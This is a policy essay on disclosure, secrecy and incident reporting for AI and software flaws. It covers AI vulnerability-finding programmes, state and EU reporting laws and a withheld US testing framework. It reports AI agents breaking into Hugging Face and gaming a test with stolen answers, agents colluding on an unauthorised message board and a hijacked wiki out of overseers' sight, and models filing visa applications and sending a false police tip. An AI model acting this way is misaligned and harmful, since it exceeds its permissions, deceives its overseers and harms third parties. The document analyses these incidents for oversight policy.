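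The intelligence agencies reported that they had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that the board had earlier decided to keep. They did not say how many they still held, so outsiders cannot tell whether they disclose most of the flaws they find. AI will also add to the board's work. Mythos has already found flaws in classified government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Some of those flaws may be in commercial software that the public also uses. A yearly review is very slow if other people's models can find the same flaws within weeks.

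### The bird flu papers

Software vendors can use a delay to write a fix, but there is usually no fix for a dangerous biological result. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but more than half of the people known to have caught it had died.

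Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature*. In December the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers while officials tried to design a way to send the full versions to scientists who needed them.

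Officials never found a workable way to share the full details of the two H5N1 bird flu papers with only selected people. They had no agreed way to decide who qualified, and export rules and freedom of information law complicated restricted sharing. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. In March, the US biosecurity advisory board considered revised versions, which made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also heard that the details could help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both were published by the end of June.

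The delay gave the US government time to write a policy for reviewing such research before it reached a journal. It protected the details less well than the board's advice implied, because Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta before the board gave it. Nobody has documented any harm from publication, though that is weak evidence about the risk of a very unlikely catastrophe. If an AI laboratory found that its model could design a more dangerous virus, a short delay could give officials time to write rules. They would need to decide beforehand who may see the details, or they would probably face the same choice between publishing everything and hiding it indefinitely.

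### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing by giving about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, so they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar tool. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, came out about two months later.

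Companies that could fix their own code did well. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws. But Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that this number came from a survey of only some partners, and that fewer than half of them said how many flaws they had patched.

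Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, did worse because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. The company said that its 90-day window had only just begun and that its count probably missed some fixes. It also acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In April, Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, had already described the procedures of the large projects whose reports he handles as "bursting at the seams".

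In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of publishing details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic cited, among other evidence, a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. This dispute matters because restricting Mythos gained defenders little time if attackers already had equally good tools.

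Critics and supporters have also drawn different conclusions from the same data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 open-source findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which only 217 (0.6%) were marked as fixed. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. *Glasswing* (2026), by Cornelißen, who runs a small flaw-finding service, compared these figures with Anthropic's dashboard. It found that Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had released fixes for 629 of them, or about 12%. This is the fairer figure for judging maintainers because it counts only the flaws they had been told about.

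The other 33,000 or so findings cast more doubt on whether delay is useful. Many are waiting for a person to check whether they are real. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. While a real flaw waits for review, its maintainer cannot fix it and an attacker's model may find it. VulnCheck recorded that findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first.

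Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. This does not show that early access prevented attacks, since Todd reports that attackers exploit flaws found by AI at about the same rate as other flaws. By October, Anthropic (2026) judged that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough.

### Laws that set a deadline

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, adopted a rule in 2023 requiring public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company may wait longer only if the Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by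 up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, a final extension can add up to another 60. These delays can total 120 days, less than a fifth of the time the Afghan super-injunction lasted, and after that the company needs an exemption from the SEC itself.

AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and the company announced the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it. Call records can reveal whom an FBI agent talks to, so officials had a plausible reason to worry. During the delay, customers did not know that hackers had their records.

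The other case looks more like a theft of model weights. F5 makes equipment that manages internet traffic for many large companies and government agencies. In August 2025 it discovered that state-backed hackers had copied some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. In September the Justice Department approved a delay in disclosing the theft. F5 announced it on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery, and released fixes for 44 flaws the same day, so its customers could reduce the danger as soon as they learned of it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also ordered federal agencies that day to install the most urgent fixes within a week.

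The SEC's delay only postpones a company's duty to disclose an incident, so a journalist who hears about it can still publish. The rule also doesn't cover AI developers that don't have to report to the SEC, or incidents that wouldn't matter to investors.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act allows a different kind of delay, which applies to sharing reports between officials rather than to publication. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to notify a national authority and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The national authority normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. In exceptional cases it may hold the report back for as long as is strictly necessary on cybersecurity grounds, for example while the maker prepares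 a fix. It must immediately tell ENISA why it is doing so and when it intends to share the report. The clause sets no maximum number of days. Its main safeguard is that ENISA knows about the delay and can ask questions.

### What the successful delays had in common

In the software cases that went well, the people who could remove the danger knew about it and were working on it. Kaminsky told the vendors, the NSA eventually told Microsoft, and F5 wrote its own fixes. Secrecy did harm when the only people who knew could not or would not act, as happened with EternalBlue for five years and may be happening now with thousands of unchecked Glasswing findings.

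The best-run delays also ended on a date or at an event that the people keeping the secret could not easily change. Project Zero publishes whether or not the vendor is ready, and F5 would have needed repeated approval from the Attorney General to wait much longer. By contrast, Anthropic missed its self-imposed deadline for disclosing flaws in other people's software, even though it had no obvious wish to hide them.

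The silence about fission research lasted for years without a fix or a deadline, so it fits neither pattern. It worked, to the extent it did, because few people in the world could repeat the measurements and a war divided them. Secrets about software flaws have lost much of that protection because anyone with a good AI model can now look for the same flaws.

A theft of model weights can't be patched, but Glasswing suggests another way to limit the harm. If someone stole a model that was good at hacking, its developer could give the makers of important software access to the same model for, say, 30 days before announcing the theft. Large companies could probably fix many flaws in that time. Volunteer maintainers would need people to help check and repair their code, in addition to the model. Without that help, most of them would still be exposed after 30 days.

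## Who must be told of an AI incident, and who can read the report?

Officials can decide whether to delay news of an AI incident only if someone tells them about it. As of December 2026, most laws that require AI developers to report incidents apply only after someone has been hurt, and the agencies that receive the reports keep them confidential. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents broke into someone else's system, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*. The main reporting duties come from three US states and the European Union.

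### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. All three require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena point out that the laws define this term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

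- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

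Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed was broader. According to the National Law Review, its reportable events included the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights and serious failures of a developer's controls. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Under the amended definition, unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or injury, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

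California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York shorten the deadline to 24 hours. The report can be brief. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what New York requires: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

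In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from members of the public. The public cannot read developers' reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

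The public will get a yearly summary containing only anonymised and aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident, so the first summary may have no incidents to cover.

These confidentiality rules bind the agency but leave the developer free to publish its own account, so they are confidential reporting in the sense used earlier, not suppression.

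### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

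The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets the exact deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report.

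The code puts the copying of model weights in the five-day category, even if nobody is injured. It defines this as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to reduce the risks, so a theft can count as resolved while the thief still has the weights.

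OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter that contains these deadlines. Meta refused to sign. Companies outside the code are bound only by the Act's vaguer standard, and the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's guidance includes them, but Fischer and Presta note that it is not binding.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests in the information they obtain, including what companies send them. They may still issue warnings, and they may share confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the United States make such an agreement, since European officials may receive reports about American companies that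 no American agency is entitled to see. A journalist can request a report under the EU's general law on access to documents, but officials can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release.

### If someone steals the weights and nobody is hurt

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, and nobody has yet used the copy in an attack. A report would be most useful at this point, because there is still time to prepare.

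| Rules | Must the developer report the theft? | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | None | Nobody |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | No | None | Nobody |
| New York's original text | Yes, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | 5 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
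| EU AI Act alone | Unclear | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

California's 24-hour rule may not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Read literally, the rule applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death, and a theft counts as a critical safety incident only after it has caused a death or injury. A developer that learned the thief was about to attack a hospital would have strong moral reasons to call the police but, on this reading, no duty to do so under SB 53.

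Laws written for other purposes may cover the theft. A listed company might have to tell investors under the stock market rules described in the previous section, and a company that lost customers' personal data along with the weights would have to notify those customers. Because these laws are meant to protect investors and customers, the disclosures would give officials little information about what the stolen model can do.

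The European answer is also less certain if the stolen model was unreleased, as the most capable models usually are at first. The dispute over the Hugging Face breach is partly about this point.

### Why the Hugging Face breach escaped the rules

California officials said the July break-in by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the event could qualify only under the deception clause.

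Arnold and Llerena, of the legal research institute LawAI, analyzed each element of that clause. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may only have been using every available means to solve the task, and the early public accounts did not say whether they tried to hide what they did. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exemption for deliberate tests probably does not apply. The hardest element to show is a "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the breach did limited financial harm and injured nobody, far short of the mass casualties the statute addresses.

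All of these conditions must be met, and a company can often judge them only after an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce that information, so a law should not require a company to have it before filing.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the EU AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report applies to developers of models already on the market. OpenAI has said that an unreleased model carried out most of the breach.

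The other side has two replies. First, one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. Second, the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's introductory text, says a developer should report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, though recitals only help judges interpret a law and create no duties themselves. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The first reply would not apply to a future breach involving only unreleased models.

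The AI Office has acted while lawyers still disagree. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic over a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. So even voluntary reporting gave European officials documents they could assess and ask questions about, which California's officials lacked.

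American states have used older legal powers instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Prosecutors can get much more information from a subpoena than from a short statutory report, but they have to know about the incident before they can issue one.

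### What the White House asked for

Federal officials were preparing for AI incidents before the summer's breaches. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a May presentation by staff of the standards institute NIST and its AI testing centre, cited the administration's plan to add AI to the government's existing incident response procedures. Anthropic's disclosure in October turned this into a demand.

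On Thursday 8 October Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications that one of its models had filed. On Friday it published a report on these and other unintended actions. The same day the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, said that AI companies had to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to an Axios report relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The directive was the task force's first "action", according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

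The task force first met formally on 15 October. It adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches, according to Hoefer. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published the voluntary guidance that defines a control incident. It recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. It also sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

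In October the task force warned companies of unspecified consequences, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. But at a meeting on 12 November, task force officials advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that they feared existing enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. Eastland's source was an official who asked not to be named because the meeting was not public.

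Accounts differ on whom the proposal would protect. Eastland describes it as an incentive for AI companies to report critical incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith. For the July breach, the first version would protect OpenAI, while the second would more naturally protect Hugging Face. Protecting the victim is easier to defend, because a company attacked by an agent may hesitate to admit that its security was weak.

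In either version, federal agencies can only promise to hold back their own enforcement. They cannot stop a victim from suing or a state from sending a subpoena, so a developer's lawyers would still have reasons to keep a report short.

### Finding out, warning the victim and telling the public

A reporting deadline leaves out the time a company takes to notice an incident, which can be most of the delay. After an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic took about two months to notice it, then only a week or two to warn the police and inform the public.

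A deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the part of the delay that comes after the company discovers the incident. If New York's 72-hour rule had covered the tip, it might have shortened the delay of more than two months by about a week. The police had reason to complain about the whole delay, since a false lead wastes a detective's time whether or not the company knows about it.

Other companies have been slow to tell governments or the public. When OpenAI discovered that an agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government, then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public,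 and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Fischer and Presta report both cases.

Delays in detecting an incident, warning victims and informing the public need different remedies. Better monitoring and logs speed up detection. Warning victims quickly requires a duty owed to them, which SB 53 does not create because its reports go to the state. Informing the public requires a separate duty to publish, and publication is the step a government might sometimes want to postpone.

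### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation is the usual model for confidential reporting. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

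The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details and return a dated slip that proves the pilot filed a report. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of the mistake in another way, a pilot who reported within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, provided the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

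NASA has received more than two million reports. It sends alerts to people who can fix a hazard and puts many of the anonymised reports in a database that anyone can search. The public learns what went wrong but not who did it. The reports cannot be used to measure how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many pilots do not report it.

After an accident, airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately, and the board investigates independently and publishes its findings. By law, its final report cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though the underlying facts can. The board does not release cockpit recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts to help explain the crash.

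Some features of pilot incident reporting transfer poorly to AI. Removing a name protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A report that said "a developer's model filed visa applications on a government website" would identify Anthropic to anyone who followed the news. Pilots also report their own errors, whereas an AI company reports on behalf of employees and shareholders with different interests. Finally, a detailed account of how an agent got out of a test environment might help an attacker, a risk that a pilot's account of a bad descent doesn't carry.

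Having one agency collect reports and another punish people would be easier to copy. The White House has put the Pentagon in charge of designing its reporting process, but the Pentagon also buys AI systems and has punished a developer that refused its terms. Companies would have less to fear from reporting to a body that doesn't award contracts.

### Proposals to collect more reports

GovAI made seven recommendations. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It wants independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an agent's actions to the company running it, and rules on which records developers must keep. It would test safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix their failures, officials would check that they did so,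 and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

Extending the rules to testing and internal use would fix the main defect that the Hugging Face case exposed. Near misses are harder to include, because almost any unexpected step by an agent arguably creates some risk, and a developer may run millions of agent sessions. An agency that received thousands of trivial reports could miss the important one, much as volunteer programmers have fallen behind on reports of software flaws.

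Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the burden by having companies report a broad range of events in little detail and applying stricter requirements only to a narrow range. A company in an emergency could send a simple notice first and a full report later, and less urgent events could be anonymised and combined in periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody was harmed. Agencies would also get investigative powers and the authority to revise the definitions as they learned which events matter.

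The evidence is strongest for independent investigation. OpenAI invited two research groups to examine the July breach but limited them to a week that excluded the warnings it had missed. An investigator with legal powers could have chosen the dates. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has asked for a more radical measure, a law requiring companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Publishing complete records would give attackers working methods, so it would be safer to let investigators read them and publish an account.

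Whether a safe harbour is worthwhile depends on how likely a hidden incident is to come out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in fines and lawsuits, while hiding it would carry a 20% chance of discovery and cost $30 million if discovered. Hiding it would then cost $6 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. It would report instead if a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting below $6 million, if the chance of discovery rose above one in three, or if the cost of a discovered cover-up rose above $50 million.

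GovAI's proposals on tracing agents and keeping records raise the chance of discovery without excusing anyone. A safe harbour also weakens a company's reason to prevent incidents. Aviation limits this problem by excluding accidents, deliberate acts and repeat offenders from protection. A general 12-month relaxation without such limits would be much less targeted, but it could still help in the short term, while companies have incidents in their logs that outsiders have not found.

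Even a well-designed rule for large developers would miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the developer of a model anyone can download cannot see how others use it. They want reports from everyone in the AI supply chain, including companies that build and deploy agents. They also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, that no standards exist for describing an AI incident, and that training can reward models for misleading the people who investigate them.

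### What confidential reports hide

A confidential report reaches people who can act on it, but it can also keep the public from seeing how well they act. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered it, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the European Commission later confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. EU law requires reports "without undue delay", so nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company complied or whether the Commission took the requirement seriously.

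A company that has filed a report can also tell journalists that it has informed the authorities and then say no more. GovAI found that the public had learned of the recent incidents only through independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI companies or their victims. Arnold and Llerena think the public discussion of the Hugging Face breach, including questions from employees of OpenAI and its rivals, will make the investigation substantially better. If a reporting law replaced voluntary publication, investigations would lose that benefit.

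If companies expected every report to be published in full, their lawyers would write the reports, and officials would learn less. Hoefer observes that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. The Commission has tried to reduce companies' fear of reporting by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

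Officials could keep most of the benefits of both confidentiality and publication by publishing part of each report. The first report under the EU code already separates the incident's dates, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved and the chain of events. After a few weeks, the Commission could publish the dates, the type of harm and the company's name without helping an attacker, and keep the detailed chain of events confidential. Investigators would also need to protect the names of staff, to avoid the kind of blame that fell on the Windscale operators.

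The theft of model weights is the main exception, because even the date of the report could alert the thief. A regulator could hold back that entry, but only until a fixed date. Without that limit, a rule meant to inform officials quickly would make it easy to keep the incident secret from everyone else.

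## What has the US government kept from the public about AI in 2026?

In 2026 the US government stopped publishing much of what it knew about AI. The information it withheld included test results, the rules for testing new models and the names of the companies that get early access to them. No public evidence shows that it ordered a company to hide an incident. The withheld information matters because government testers may be the first people outside a company to learn that a model has a dangerous capability. Even if companies report every AI incident, the public can judge how officials respond only from what officials publish.

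### The page that disappeared in May

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let its testing centre, CAISI, check new models for security flaws before their public release. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the announcement's page showed an error message on 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's site. The department and the White House did not immediately answer questions about the change.

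The press had already covered the agreements, so removing the page kept almost nothing secret. But it took away the official text, which people could have used to check later claims about what the companies had agreed to. The cause may have been something as ordinary as a website reorganisation, but three months later a member of Congress was still asking about the removal.

### What the June order classified

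President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It treats two parts of AI testing differently.

Section 3(a) directs several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that uses a fixed set of test tasks to measure how good models are at hacking. The agencies must also set the score or other threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

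Under Section 3(b), the agencies must design a voluntary framework of procedures for working with developers. A developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The order does not describe the framework as classified or require anyone to publish it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for AI models.

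The order also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and coordinate fixes. The White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, with a short press release that named no participating companies.

### The instruction to CAISI

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, the sources said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The sources also said the instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and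 sharing its findings inside the government. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Nobody has published the instruction, but outsiders can see part of its effect. CAISI released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. By November, the Associated Press was reporting as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

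Despite the halt, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a 13 August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna quoted the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to hack. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or for work with a foreign partner that could have published without them. If they publish only about Chinese models, readers will learn very little about the American models that most of them use.

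The instruction also means that if CAISI finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased American model, the public will now hear about it only if the developer discloses it. CAISI can still tell the developer and other agencies.

### A framework for companies' eyes only

On Monday 3 August, a White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what it contained. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quoted the official as saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

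The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies outside the meetings did not know what it required, and allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House withheld the framework for national security, to avoid outside criticism or for some other reason.

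Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group sought the procedures, the participants, how officials chose them, and the legal authority, but the complaint stressed that it was not seeking the classified tests or thresholds.

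Part of Protect Democracy's argument concerned the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on it, and outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research had reconstructed it from about 1,300 records of what the agents did. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy pointed out that the people now trying to prevent a repeat could not tell whether the government's framework tested for this kind of failure. It may not, because the order is about how well models can hack and who gets them before release, so a control incident inside a developer's own test environment might fall outside the framework.

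GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to lapse on 30 September, and Congress had to decide whether to renew it without seeing the terms on which companies took part in GOLD EAGLE.

### The government's reasons for refusing

The first response to the lawsuit came in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages of records, nearly all blacked out. The records showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

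Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement on producing documents. On 30 October Cairncross's office nevertheless refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The most detailed account of the refusal is on a small website, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarised the letter and the accompanying index of withheld records. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all:

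- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order from May, which the government offered as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in total, telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

For the framework, the letter cited FOIA's Exemption 1, which covers information properly classified for national security, and claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage". This is hard to reconcile with the August remark, which strongly implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or officials may have classified the document later. The presidential order on classification allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official's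 involvement.

A third possibility is that only some passages are secret, such as a reference to the threshold. Under FOIA, the government would then have to release whatever it could reasonably separate from them, but it told Protect Democracy that it could not separate anything. That is surprising for seven pages on a subject the executive order had already outlined publicly, including the 30-day access period and the role of trusted partners.

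The government's other grounds vary in strength. Exemption 3 protects information that another law makes confidential, and the government cites the 2015 law on cyber threats. That law was meant for technical information that companies share with officials, so it seems an odd fit for a procedure that officials wrote. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice. It fits the draft order well but the framework less well, because courts have held that agencies cannot use it to hide finished rules they are applying. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not a rule.

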